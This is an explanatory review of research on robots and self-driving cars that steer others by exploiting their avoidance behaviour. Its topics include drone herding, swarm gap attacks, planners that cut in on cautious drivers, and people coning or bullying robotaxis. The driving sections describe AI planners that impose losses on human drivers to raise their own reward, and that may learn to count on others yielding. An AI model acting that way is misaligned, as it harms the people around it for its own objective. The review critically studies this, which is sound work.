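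The intruder in this model is easier to control than the hijacked drone in the repulsive cage. Once the defenders are in position close to it, its direction depends only on them and the buildings, and no longer on its attraction to the protected area. The hijacker can issue hostile commands at every step, however close the defenders are. A real intruder would probably be somewhere between the two, and might keep looking for a way past the defenders.

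Herding by repulsion can also fail if the defenders have the wrong formula for the intruders' response. In *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment* (2019), Chipade and Panagou therefore propose a closed net around a whole group of intruders. The defenders are the corners of the net, and ropes or other barriers connect them. They first form a half circle across the intruders' expected path, then close the ring around the group and move it to the safe area. The defenders only have to assume that the intruders will avoid hitting the defenders and the barriers, so they need no exact formula for the intruders' response.

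The number of defenders depends on how tightly the net has to fit. The net is a regular polygon, whose sides are closer to the centre than its corners, so with too few corners the sides would cut into the space the intruders occupy. Let q be the radius of the intruding group divided by the largest radius the net can have, with an allowance for positioning errors in both. The minimum number of defenders is then

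180° / arccos(q), rounded up.

If the net can be twice as wide as the group, q is 0.5 and three defenders are enough. It takes five at q = 0.8 and ten at q = 0.95, when the buildings leave barely more room than the group needs.

In Chipade and Panagou's simulation of the net, five defenders took four intruders to the safe area without a collision. The intruders stayed together as a flock, which the method requires because if they scattered before the ring closed, some would be outside it. The defenders also have to form the half circle before the intruders get too close to the protected area, so the method depends on early detection.

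More recent studies, including the dual-stage framework of Wang and colleagues, keep the basic idea. Petruzziello and colleagues cite other recent work that derives scaling laws for herding. They see their own work as different in three ways. Their target is a former team member now under an opponent's command, and their defenders need neither a closed net nor a physical barrier. Their proof also compares the defenders with an ideal planner, whereas earlier work typically shows that herding is stable or converges in finite time, or describes how it scales.

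### Gaps in a guarding swarm

Hostile robots can also exploit avoidance from inside a group. Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020), in *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, studied simulated robots that guard a site by circling it. Each robot keeps a set distance from the site and moves away from its nearest neighbour, which spreads the robots evenly around the ring. The robots don't communicate, so they can't check whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm. Hostile robots can join the ring and make the others move away, opening a gap through which someone could reach the site.

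Wolf and colleagues ran 9,072 simulations, three for each combination of settings, and measured the largest gap as a share of the whole ring. On average, two hostile robots opened a gap of about 23.5% in a swarm of eight, but only 6.5% in a swarm of 64. Eight hostile robots did little better against the larger swarm, opening a gap of 7.8%.

Larger swarms look safer by this measure, but their robots are also normally closer together. Evenly spaced, eight robots are 12.5% of the ring apart and 64 robots are about 1.6% apart. If the measure counts the whole distance between neighbours, the two hostile robots roughly doubled the normal spacing in the small swarm and quadrupled it in the large one. Whether the gap's absolute size or its size relative to normal spacing matters more depends on how wide a gap an intruder needs. The measure takes the largest gap at any time in 10,000 rounds, however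 briefly it lasts.

The attack failed when the rule for keeping apart moved the robots twice as far per round as the rule for keeping their distance from the site. In that setting, the hostile robots never opened a gap. The average gap was between 16% and 18% when the two rules were equally strong, and 19% when the site rule was twice as strong. Wolf and colleagues explain that reacting more strongly to neighbours lets the robots give priority to getting away from a hostile one, though one might expect it to make them easier to push around.

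The result may not carry over to other swarms. The guarding robots' task includes spreading around the ring, which they do by moving away from neighbours, so strengthening this rule also helps them close gaps. In the *Crowd Vetting* study, by contrast, the robots' collision avoidance competed with their task of surrounding a vehicle.

### Speed, sensing and numbers

In most of these designs the steerer is faster than its target, or can at least move further per step than the target's own command allows. This is because a steerer can only push the target away from itself, so it has to get to the other side of the target to reverse the push. At a distance of 1 metre, that means travelling a half circle of about 3.1 metres while keeping up with the target. Several steerers can share this work, since one may already be on the right side.

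A steerer that speeds up or moves too fast for its target to avoid is likely to cause a crash. Chipade and Panagou limit the defenders moving the closed net to a lower acceleration than the intruders can manage, so that the intruders have time to react. The safety filter has a similar limit, because a target can't get away from a steerer that drives faster than the target's top speed.

Steerers also need to know where the target is at every step and how it will respond. The designs generally give the steerers accurate positions. Li and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on herding also gave the herders the target's response rule in advance, whereas their attacker has to learn it. Fleet operators know what avoidance software their own drones run, so the repulsive cage is more plausible for a hijacked member of the fleet than for a stranger's drone.

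The number of robots needed to steer another depends on the task. Li and colleagues needed only one attacker, because their victim was already travelling and had to end up in one place. Holding a drone inside a region is harder, since the hijacker can try to leave in any direction. The repulsive cage simulation used five defenders, but it doesn't show that five is the minimum.

Few of these designs have been tested outside simulation. Li and colleagues ran laboratory trials, and Chipade and Panagou cite experiments in which a drone herded a flock of birds. Petruzziello and colleagues also list a 2021 paper on the closed net with the subtitle "Theory and experiments". The evidence for their own cage, the arc behind a single intruder and the gaps in the guarding swarm comes from simulations. On a real pavement, a steerer would have to track its target without ceiling cameras, and pedestrians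 would also trigger the target's avoidance.

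## Do self-driving cars exploit cautious human drivers?

A self-driving car tracks the vehicles around it and predicts where they will go, so it has much of what it would need to steer their drivers. Most human drivers brake when something moves into their path, and a self-driving car could use this to get ahead. Its *planner*, the program that chooses its manoeuvres, determines whether it does. Researchers have built planners that make drivers brake or change lanes, and one of these worked on real people in a driving simulator. There is much less evidence about cars on public roads.

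### From predicting a driver to using the prediction

Self-driving cars have traditionally treated other drivers as moving obstacles. The planner predicts a path for each vehicle, for example by assuming it will hold its speed, and then plans a route that avoids those paths. A car with such a planner can wait a long time to merge, because nothing it does changes the predicted path of the vehicle behind.

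In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues proposed a planner that predicts how a human driver will react to the car's own actions. It needs a model of the driver's priorities, such as keeping up speed, staying in the lane and avoiding collisions. To find the weight of each priority, the researchers recorded a person driving in a simulator and calculated which weights made those recordings most likely. For each manoeuvre the car might make, the planner works out which response would suit the driver best and predicts that the driver will respond that way. It then chooses the manoeuvre whose predicted response leads to the best result for the car.

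This is the steerer's problem in a leader-follower game, with the car as leader and the driver as follower. The car maximises its *reward*, a score for how well the drive is going.

The planner starts from a rough manoeuvre and improves it by small changes. For each change it calculates

change in reward = direct effect of the car's move + effect of the driver's changed reply.

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle assumes the driver won't react to the car's moves, so the last term is always zero. Sadigh's planner calculates how much the driver's best response would change, so it can find moves that help the car only because the driver responds.

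Suppose a car has to change lanes while a driver is coming up in the next lane. Waiting for the driver to pass would delay the car by 4 seconds. If the car moves over at once, the driver can brake and lose 2 seconds, or hold speed and crash, which is as bad for each of them as losing 1,000 seconds. A planner that assumes the driver will hold speed waits, because a 4-second delay is better than a crash. If the planner instead works out how the driver would respond, it predicts that the driver will brake, since losing 2 seconds is also better than a crash. The car then moves over, because it can do so without any delay.

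The car still moves over if braking would delay the driver by 10 seconds, because the driver still prefers the delay to a crash. The driver then loses 10 seconds so that the car can save 4. The planner uses the driver's loss to predict how the driver will respond, but does not subtract it from the car's reward. Dragan and co-authors (2018) observe that cars start to go from too conservative to too aggressive as they get better at optimising safety, efficiency and driving quality, and propose a courtesy term that would count such losses.

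Cautious drivers would suffer most. As in the game of chicken, cutting in is worthwhile only if the other driver is likely enough to yield, which with these numbers means braking more than 99.6% of the time. A planner that could tell drivers apart would cut in on those who almost always brake and wait for the others. The 2016 planner treated the driver's most likely response as certain instead of weighing these probabilities.

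### Ten drivers in a simulator

The car cut in as a result of the optimisation, without hand-written rules for signalling to drivers. Sadigh and colleagues stress that nobody programmed it to do so, but they did write the reward, which differed between the parts of their work.

In the tests with real people, the researchers rewarded the car for having a specific effect on the driver. To slow a driver down, they added a penalty that grew with the square of the driver's speed. The planner moved the car in front of the driver to make them brake. In simulations, the researchers also tried rewarding the car only for reaching its destination quickly. The planner again merged in front of the driver, this time to get ahead. This is closer to what most people would call exploitation, but the driver in these simulations was a computer model.

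The ten people in the user study had held a licence for at least two years and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. On the simulated highway, they drove significantly slower when the self-driving car's reward penalised their speed. In another scenario, the car sat across two lanes, and drivers moved left or right into the remaining one, as the reward required. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first than when it had no reward for letting them through. The same method can therefore make a car give way more clearly or push in.

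People's speeds and positions shifted in the intended direction but did not match the model's predictions exactly. Such errors matter more on a road than in a simulator, where a driver who fails to brake isn't hurt. The planner also assumes that the driver's priorities don't change. A driver who had learned to expect such cut-ins might close the gap instead of braking, and the researchers acknowledged that their model would not work well against an adversary.

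*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this research, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. The efficiency claim follows fairly directly from how the planner works. A simulator study of ten people can't establish the safety claim, because serious crashes are so rare that comparing crash rates would take a very large amount of real driving.

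### Testing a driver before using the reaction

One person's recorded driving doesn't reliably predict how others will drive, so the same research group added a reward to the planner for gaining information about the driver. The car might edge towards the next lane or brake slightly in front of a driver, and use the reaction to judge whether that driver was attentive. The robot that herded another into a trap learned the other robot's response rule in a similar way. In simulations and a user study, the probing car identified a driver's state more accurately than one that only watched.

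*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) combined such tests with influence. In its first scenario, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second on a two-lane highway, ahead of a driver who prefers 25. A car that only observes will underestimate this preference, because the driver has had to follow at the car's speed. The probing car alternates five seconds of observation with five seconds of manoeuvres chosen to change its estimate as much as possible. After 50 seconds, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for a car that only observed.

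The researchers had set a cutoff of 23, so the probing car now acted. It drew level with the widest gap in the faster lane and braked to block the driver, who changed lanes and ended up travelling about 20% faster. Wang and colleagues present this as a service because, they argue, many drivers stay in their lane out of egocentric habit until another vehicle blocks them. The driver has no say in whether to receive it, and the other traffic had to adjust its speed for the lane change.

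In the second scenario, the lane is about to end and the gaps in the next lane are too small for a human driver to merge into. The car merges first, then slows down to open a gap for the driver behind it. It had estimated from its tests that the driver wanted about 48 metres of space, while a car that only watched the driver estimated 109. The smaller gap reduced braking and accelerating by 40% for the car, 14% for the driver and 38% for the surrounding traffic. The car still relies on the traffic behind the gap to slow down, so helping the driver merge delays other people.

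All the human drivers in these simulations followed the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the gap they want at the moment, and a their maximum acceleration. Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and wants to reach 25, with a at 0.73 metres per second squared, as in the simulation. If the gap equals the one the driver wants, the formula gives gentle braking of 0.3 metres per second squared. If a car cuts in and halves the gap, the braking rises to about 2.5, more than eight times as hard. A simulated driver always responds this way, but a real one might be looking at a phone or refuse to let the car in.

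### Influence as a requirement

A planner that maximises a reward will influence a driver only as far as doing so increases that reward. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Chari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the desired effect as a constraint that the car's controls must meet, using the barrier functions that also underlie safety filters. If the goal is to keep a driver below some maximum speed, for example, the constrained quantity is that maximum minus the driver's speed. The car's program then works backwards through the driver model to find what the car must do to slow the driver down.

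They tried the method in nine basic scenarios, some with several self-driving cars acting together, and in two larger case studies of 100 simulated runs each. In one case study, a self-driving car adjusted its speed to make a tailgater keep a larger distance and drive more smoothly. The tailgater's average *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, was significantly lower than when the car in front drove normally. The method works even on people who are not cautious at all, because the model of an aggressive driver also brakes when the gap gets too small.

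In the other case study, self-driving cars on a three-lane highway sorted human drivers into lanes by the speed they preferred. Average speed rose significantly, and drivers got closer to the speed they wanted. But Chari and colleagues compared traffic at the start of each run with traffic two minutes later, and did not run the same traffic without the self-driving cars' influence. Some drivers might have sped up or found a better lane anyway, so it is unclear how much the sorting helped. The method also assumes each driver's habits are known, and the drivers again followed the intelligent driver model, with some random variation.

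### Clearing a lane

Self-driving cars can also influence human drivers to benefit traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that self-driving cars can follow one another closely, in a *platoon*. This works only if one is directly behind another in the same lane, and human drivers are usually in between.

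In one of their examples a car is 4 metres long, a self-driving car leaves 11 metres behind another self-driving car, and every other gap is 30 metres. If half the cars drive themselves and the order is random, only a quarter of all cars get the short gap. The average car then takes up

4 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 30 = 29.25 metres.

If all the self-driving cars line up, half of all cars get the short gap and the average falls to 24.5 metres, so the road can hold about 19% more traffic. The researchers put the maximum gain in this example, over all possible mixes of cars, at about 20%. They say this could roughly halve the delay caused by congestion, because in a common formula that delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity.

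To line up, the self-driving cars have to get human drivers out of the way. They first change lanes, relying on the drivers behind to be cautious and slow down. A self-driving car with a human driver behind it then slows down until that driver loses patience and changes lanes. Once the lane is clear, the remaining self-driving cars close the gap.

Lazar and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane road with 20 vehicles, using Sadigh's planner. Capacity was mostly between the level without influence and the theoretical maximum, and was closer to the maximum when there were fewer self-driving cars. The human drivers were programs whose priorities came from recorded human driving. The researchers emphasise that no real people took part and that differences between people could affect the results a lot. Capacity measures only how many vehicles fit on the road, so it leaves out the time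 drivers lose while the cars clear the lane.

A model of drivers can also lead a car to give way. In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022) rated drivers by how much they speed, overtake and weave through traffic, and used the rating to estimate their appetite for risk. Their planner yields to aggressive drivers and keeps a greater distance from them. Of 27 people who looked at paths the planner had generated, 26 could tell an aggressive driver from a conservative one, but none of them drove alongside a car using the planner. The planner is meant to improve safety, but it could still leave cautious drivers worse off than aggressive ones, because it makes these allowances only for people who drive dangerously.

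### Does training teach a car to count on others?

A planner can come to rely on drivers' reactions even if nobody gives it a model of them. Many newer planners learn by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward for reaching the destination and penalties for crashing. If every simulated car brakes in time when the planner cuts in, cutting in never causes a crash, so the planner isn't penalized for it.

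Most driving benchmarks control the surrounding traffic with a formula called the intelligent driver model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes this traffic as predictable and cooperative, and warns that a planner trained in it can learn to exploit the formula's quirks instead of learning to deal with drivers in general. The paper's own benchmark therefore places planners among cautious simulated cars, aggressive ones, and replays of real vehicles' recorded movements, which do not react to the planner.

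The most relevant planner learned by *self-play*, in which one program drives every car in the scene and practises against itself. The researchers tested it in 1,000 crowded scenes from Waymo's recordings. A run scored zero if the planner caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Other runs scored up to 100, based on comfort and lane-keeping. The table compares the self-play planner's average scores with those of a rule-based planner that usually drives conservatively.

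| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cars trained by self-play in the same way | 59 | 29 |
| Aggressive cars | 46 | 21 |
| Intelligent driver model | 45 | 24 |
| Cautious cars | 40 | 8 |
| Recorded cars that do not react | 37 | 21 |

Training with a reward for arriving made the planner assertive, which helped in crowded scenes. Its advantage was much smaller in a random sample of mostly simpler scenes, and the rule-based planner did better in several kinds of traffic. Assertiveness seems useful mainly where a car has to negotiate with others for space.

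The self-play planner rarely caused collisions among cars trained in the same way. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars following the intelligent driver model, and further training, up to 100 billion steps, did not eliminate the difference. The rate was highest among recorded cars, which can't brake in response to the planner. Dependence on other cars yielding would help explain this pattern, but collisions also rose among cars following the intelligent driver model, which do brake for a car ahead. The planner may do badly in any traffic that differs from its training traffic.

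This planner scored lower among cautious cars than among aggressive ones, which also does not fit a simple story of exploitation, since a planner that had learned to take advantage of caution should do well among cautious cars. The rule-based planner did worst of all, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to yielding cars blocking its way. The cautious cars drive slowly and keep large gaps, so in dense traffic they can obstruct a planner as well as give it room to move.

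A direct test would be to train the same planner twice, once among cars that always brake and once among cars that sometimes don't, then count how often each version cuts in and how often it crashes when the other driver holds their speed. Distelzweig's team did not make this comparison. They found that planners can depend heavily on the traffic they trained in, which makes it plausible that planners learn to rely on other drivers yielding, but their results do not isolate that effect. The team credits another project, GigaFlow, with producing robust planners by varying the priorities of its simulated cars over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, and similar variation would likely reduce any such reliance.

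Better simulators may not solve the problem. *ReactSim-Bench*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), tests whether simulated traffic responds sensibly when a self-driving car drives differently from the car in the recording. It contains 2,636 scenes in which the car turns elsewhere, shifts sideways or changes its speed. If the surrounding vehicles just replayed their recorded movements instead of reacting, at least one would hit the car in 83% of the scenes.

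The benchmark grades these reactions on safety, compliance with traffic rules and physical feasibility, but not on how often a real driver would have reacted that way. Simulated drivers who always brake in time could score very well on safety, but a planner trained among them would get no practice with drivers who look away or decide not to yield.

### Aggressive modes on public roads

Some cars already let their owners choose how assertively they drive. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile named "Mad Max" for its driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes by itself but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla said the profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry", the next fastest. The US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information about the profile the same month. Waymo's robotaxis, which have no driver to choose such a setting, have also become more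 assertive.

An aggressive mode does not show that the planner relies on other drivers braking. A car that changes lanes more often pulls in front of more drivers, so it will probably make more of them slow down even if its planner treats them all as moving obstacles. A company could also make its cars more assertive by having them accept smaller gaps, without modelling how other drivers respond.

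Outside observers could test whether a self-driving car exploits cautious drivers by comparing the gaps it accepts when cutting in front of drivers who have been leaving plenty of room and drivers who have been closing up. A car that accepts the same gaps with everyone may be aggressive, but it isn't singling out cautious drivers. If it accepts smaller gaps when the driver behind seems likely to yield, its planner is using that driver's caution, whether an engineer intended this or training produced it.

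Researchers could measure the effect on other people by recording how hard the driver behind brakes after a self-driving car merges, and comparing this with merges by human drivers in similar traffic. There appear to be no such public measurements for "Mad Max" or for Waymo's more assertive driving. They would be particularly useful for modes that an owner selects, because the owner saves time while the drivers behind have to brake.

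## Do people exploit cautious self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars record the traffic around them, so it is easier to study how human drivers treat these cars than how the cars affect drivers. The recordings suggest that people cut in closer to a Waymo than to other cars, but it is much less clear that they do so to exploit its caution.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using recordings that Waymo has released for research. Each recording lasts 9.1 seconds and tracks the Waymo and nearby road users ten times a second. The researchers searched 25,906 recordings from highways and other main roads for cut-ins, in which a car moves from the next lane to a short distance ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles near it.

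They measured the gap between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the vehicle behind it, at the moment the car entered the lane. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven vehicles. With this many cut-ins, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a great deal. In a random pair with one cut-in from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo has the smaller gap about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

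| Gap on entering the lane | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The very shortest gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo. This fits poorly with the idea that drivers exploit it, since a driver who fully trusted the car to brake could cut in even when the gap was very short. Alhuraish and colleagues think the Waymo's reliable braking may prevent such small gaps from lasting. The Waymo also keeps a larger distance from the car ahead, so drivers may seldom need to squeeze in.

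Speed could explain part of the difference, because the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo happened in faster traffic. The researchers repeated the comparison using only cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour, and most of the difference remained, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 metres. But they did not match the cut-ins by the speed of the car moving in or by the type of road. Traffic can move at 50 kilometres per hour on both a crowded freeway and an open city street, and people may change lanes differently on them. Traffic density may also differ, since the human-driven vehicles could be up to 75 metres from the Waymo.

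A bigger problem is that most of the gaps ahead of the Waymo were growing. In about 91% of these cut-ins, the car moving in was at least as fast as the Waymo. The median speed difference was 6.9 kilometres per hour, which adds about 1.9 metres to the gap every second. The median for cut-ins ahead of human-driven vehicles was 3.8 kilometres per hour, or about 1.1 metres per second. At these rates, the smaller gap ahead of the Waymo would match the gap ahead of a human-driven vehicle in a little over two seconds. Alhuraish and colleagues describe the larger speed difference as a higher closing speed and take it as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to make room. But a car that is pulling away needs less room. Many of these drivers may have overtaken a slow vehicle and moved back in, as they would have with a slow human driver.

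The paper also contradicts itself in places. One passage describes the Waymo as the faster vehicle in those 91% of cases, which does not fit the speeds reported elsewhere in the paper. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap on entry. This is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper, as the paper defines them. Someone should repeat the analysis before carmakers rely on the two-metre figure. The recordings are also probably too old to reflect Waymo's more assertive driving, since Waymo first released this dataset in March 2021 (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2022, *Sharing the Road*).

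### Exploitation or an accurate reading?

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Some drivers may exploit the Waymo deliberately, because they know it won't speed up to close a gap or protest when they take it. Others may have adjusted, perhaps without noticing, to a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. A 7-metre gap ahead of such a car may be no more dangerous than a 9-metre gap ahead of a driver who could be looking at a phone. Both explanations could apply to the same driver, but only deliberate exploitation counts as steering, because steering has to be intentional.

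The recordings can't settle this because they don't show what drivers intended. The study also covers only the gaps that drivers took. Data on the gaps they refused would show whether drivers who refuse a 7-metre gap ahead of an ordinary car will take the same gap ahead of a Waymo. If drivers refuse such gaps equally often ahead of both kinds of car, the difference probably comes from the traffic around the Waymo.

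Another test would be to send the same car down the same roads with and without its self-driving markings. If drivers cut in closer only when they recognise the car as self-driving, its speed or following distance can't be the whole explanation, and their beliefs about it must matter. To tell whether drivers are deliberately exploiting the car or just correctly expecting it to brake, researchers would still have to ask them, or vary how much they gain by cutting in. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) cites a German simulator study in which people under time pressure were more likely to pull out in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. That behaviour looks more like exploitation, but the study involved only 17 people and no real risk.

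In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo's speed typically fell by 2.4 kilometres per hour, compared with 1.4 for human-driven vehicles. Whatever they intended, most of these drivers therefore slowed the Waymo only slightly.

### One driver, two disguises

Soni and colleagues ran something close to the test with and without markings. They recruited 18 men, who drove their own cars along a quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands and repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. On some runs the Prius looked like an ordinary car. On others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see. The same professional drove it on every run and tried to keep to the same speeds.

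In each run, the Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour while the participant waited in a parking area. The participant did not pull out, but lowered a hand when it became too late to do so in front of the car. This gave the participant's *critical gap*, the smallest gap he would accept. The critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius looked self-driving.

Before the last three of these runs, half the participants read that the self-driving car avoided risks and could predict what other road users would do. Their average critical gap then fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a difference of about 14 metres at 40 kilometres per hour. After overtaking the Prius, these drivers moved back in 1.3 seconds ahead of it, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs without any information. The other participants read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and this made no significant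 difference. Several participants explained that they could see a person in the car who would take over if something went wrong.

The car's appearance did not significantly affect how closely participants followed it, how long they took to overtake or how much room they left at the side. Soni and colleagues point out that differences arose only when the participant would be in front of the Prius, and so relied on it to keep its distance. One would expect this if people count on a self-driving car's safety behaviour. Since the Prius drove the same way in both disguises, participants must have been responding to what they believed about it.

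Still, the experiment makes the effect easy to produce. The researchers showed participants pictures of both disguises beforehand, so participants may have guessed that they were supposed to treat the two differently. Most participants had a background in science or engineering. Lowering a hand also carries no physical risk, whereas a driver who misjudges a real gap can be hit.

### Following a self-driving car

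Several studies have looked at how closely people follow self-driving cars. These studies are less relevant to steering, because a driver who stays behind a car doesn't make it yield, but they show whether people trust these cars to behave predictably.

The results conflict. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019), people drove the last of three cars in a line. The middle car was either an automated Chevrolet Bolt or a human-driven car, and the front car repeated speeds recorded in freeway traffic. People drove significantly differently behind the Bolt and seemed more comfortable. Soni and colleagues, who list the study as having nine participants, summarise the result as smaller headways (the time or distance to the car ahead) and smoother driving.

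Wen and others used Waymo's recordings to study real traffic in 2022. According to *MetaFollower* (2024), they found that drivers behind a self-driving car kept shorter headways, drove more smoothly and had more time before a possible collision. Alhuraish and colleagues cite both this study and the Bolt experiment as evidence of more variable driving, but these summaries report the opposite. They also say Soni and colleagues found shorter following headways, but the Dutch test found no difference.

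Speed may explain some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues compared 229 cases of a human driver following a Waymo on a highway with 1,246 cases of one following another human driver. Drivers followed the Waymo more closely at speeds below 42 kilometres per hour, and were about 1.5 metres closer at 30 kilometres per hour. They stayed further back above 103 kilometres per hour, and there was no significant difference between these speeds. Drivers also left 0.78 metres more room at the side when passing a Waymo, although this result is based on only 63 passes. People who saw the cars only as easy targets would have little reason to give them extra room.

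Drivers' trust in the technology also seems to affect how closely they follow automated cars. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers behind an automated car. Those who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely than a human-driven one, sceptics stayed further back, and neutral drivers treated the two alike. The differences disappeared when the drivers could not tell which car was automated.

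Drivers' opinions of self-driving cars don't explain all of the effect in real traffic. *Beyond behavioural change* examined recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars and found three other causes of shorter headways: traffic was in a different state when human drivers followed the self-driving cars, the cars varied their driving less, and their driving style differed from that of humans. A steady car is easier to follow closely, whether or not a human is driving it. The same objection applies to the cut-in study, which also compares a single fleet with a wide mix of human drivers.

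### Stopping robotaxis on purpose

The clearest cases of exploitation come from activists in San Francisco. In July 2023, California was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could run paid robotaxis in the city around the clock. Safe Street Rebel, a group that wants fewer cars of any kind, began placing traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars, which made the cars stop. Fortune (2023) reported that the group called its campaign the "Week of Cone" and urged others to join in, but only with empty cars.

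A Mission Local reporter accompanied the group on Saturday 8 July, the fourth night of the campaign. Four people set out on bicycles at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car, a Cruise, at 10:40 p.m. KQED published a photograph of members of the group stopping another Cruise on 11 July. Waymo called the group's actions "vandalism", according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

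In a 23 July post quoted by KSL TV, the group joked that "Comrade Cruise" had hemmed in drivers by stalling two of its cars at opposite ends of a block. The group did not claim to have stopped these cars, but anyone who stops robotaxis on purpose could block other drivers in the same way.

Passengers can also suffer. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism against a Waymo that left its passenger helpless and in grave danger. A human driver who feels threatened may edge through a crowd, but a car that always stops for people can't get its passenger away from them. In another case, which Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator, an SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo, waited for it to stop and then reversed into it twice.

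Self-driving cars sometimes block streets for reasons other than caution or exploitation. Waymos held up traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 because they had run out of charge, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

### Cars that stop for harmless objects

Activists had to touch the cars, but some driving software will stop for things that are not on the road. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues searched for such flaws in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They tested three versions of the planner component that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes.

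The researchers had to decide when stopping is a mistake, since a car should stop for a box in its lane. They wrote down conditions under which an object should not affect the car's driving, such as when a bicycle is parked completely off the road. Their tool added objects that met these conditions to simulated traffic and recorded a flaw whenever the planner abandoned what it had been doing. The tool changed the objects step by step, keeping the changes that brought the planner closer to that point.

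They found nine flaws, at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one case, the software added a fixed safety margin around roadside objects and then judged a lane too narrow, although the car would have fitted. In another, the car abandoned a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

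Wan and colleagues confirmed the consequences in simulation and with data recorded by real vehicles, but did not attack any car in traffic. Waymo also does not use Apollo or Autoware. However, the paper describes a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way. The researchers suspect a similar flaw because the car's display showed the cones correctly. Remote staff tried to help twice and made matters worse. There is no sign that anyone placed the cones to trap the car.

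Waymo, Uber and Volvo had reported before Rojas did that human drivers were "bullying" their cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their caution. None of these reports includes a count of incidents.

### Does excessive caution cause crashes?

In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Kai Williams and a co-author looked for signs of this by reviewing 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. All of them caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those Waymos were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, as any driver would, and six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. When the Waymo itself made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious.

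In the worst example, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely, but after more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass the Waymo hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. In two other crashes, the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there.

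Stopping can also be the wrong response after a crash. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The article suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a collision because of a 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet while pulling over.

These cases show that caution can cause harm, but they don't show whether cautious cars crash more. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) notes that in 73% of crashes in automated mode in California, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind. A car that rarely hits anything will have a high share of such crashes even if it is hit no more often than other cars, so the number per mile is more informative about whether automated cars keep surprising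 the drivers behind them.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated such rates in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies must report even trivial bumps. Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

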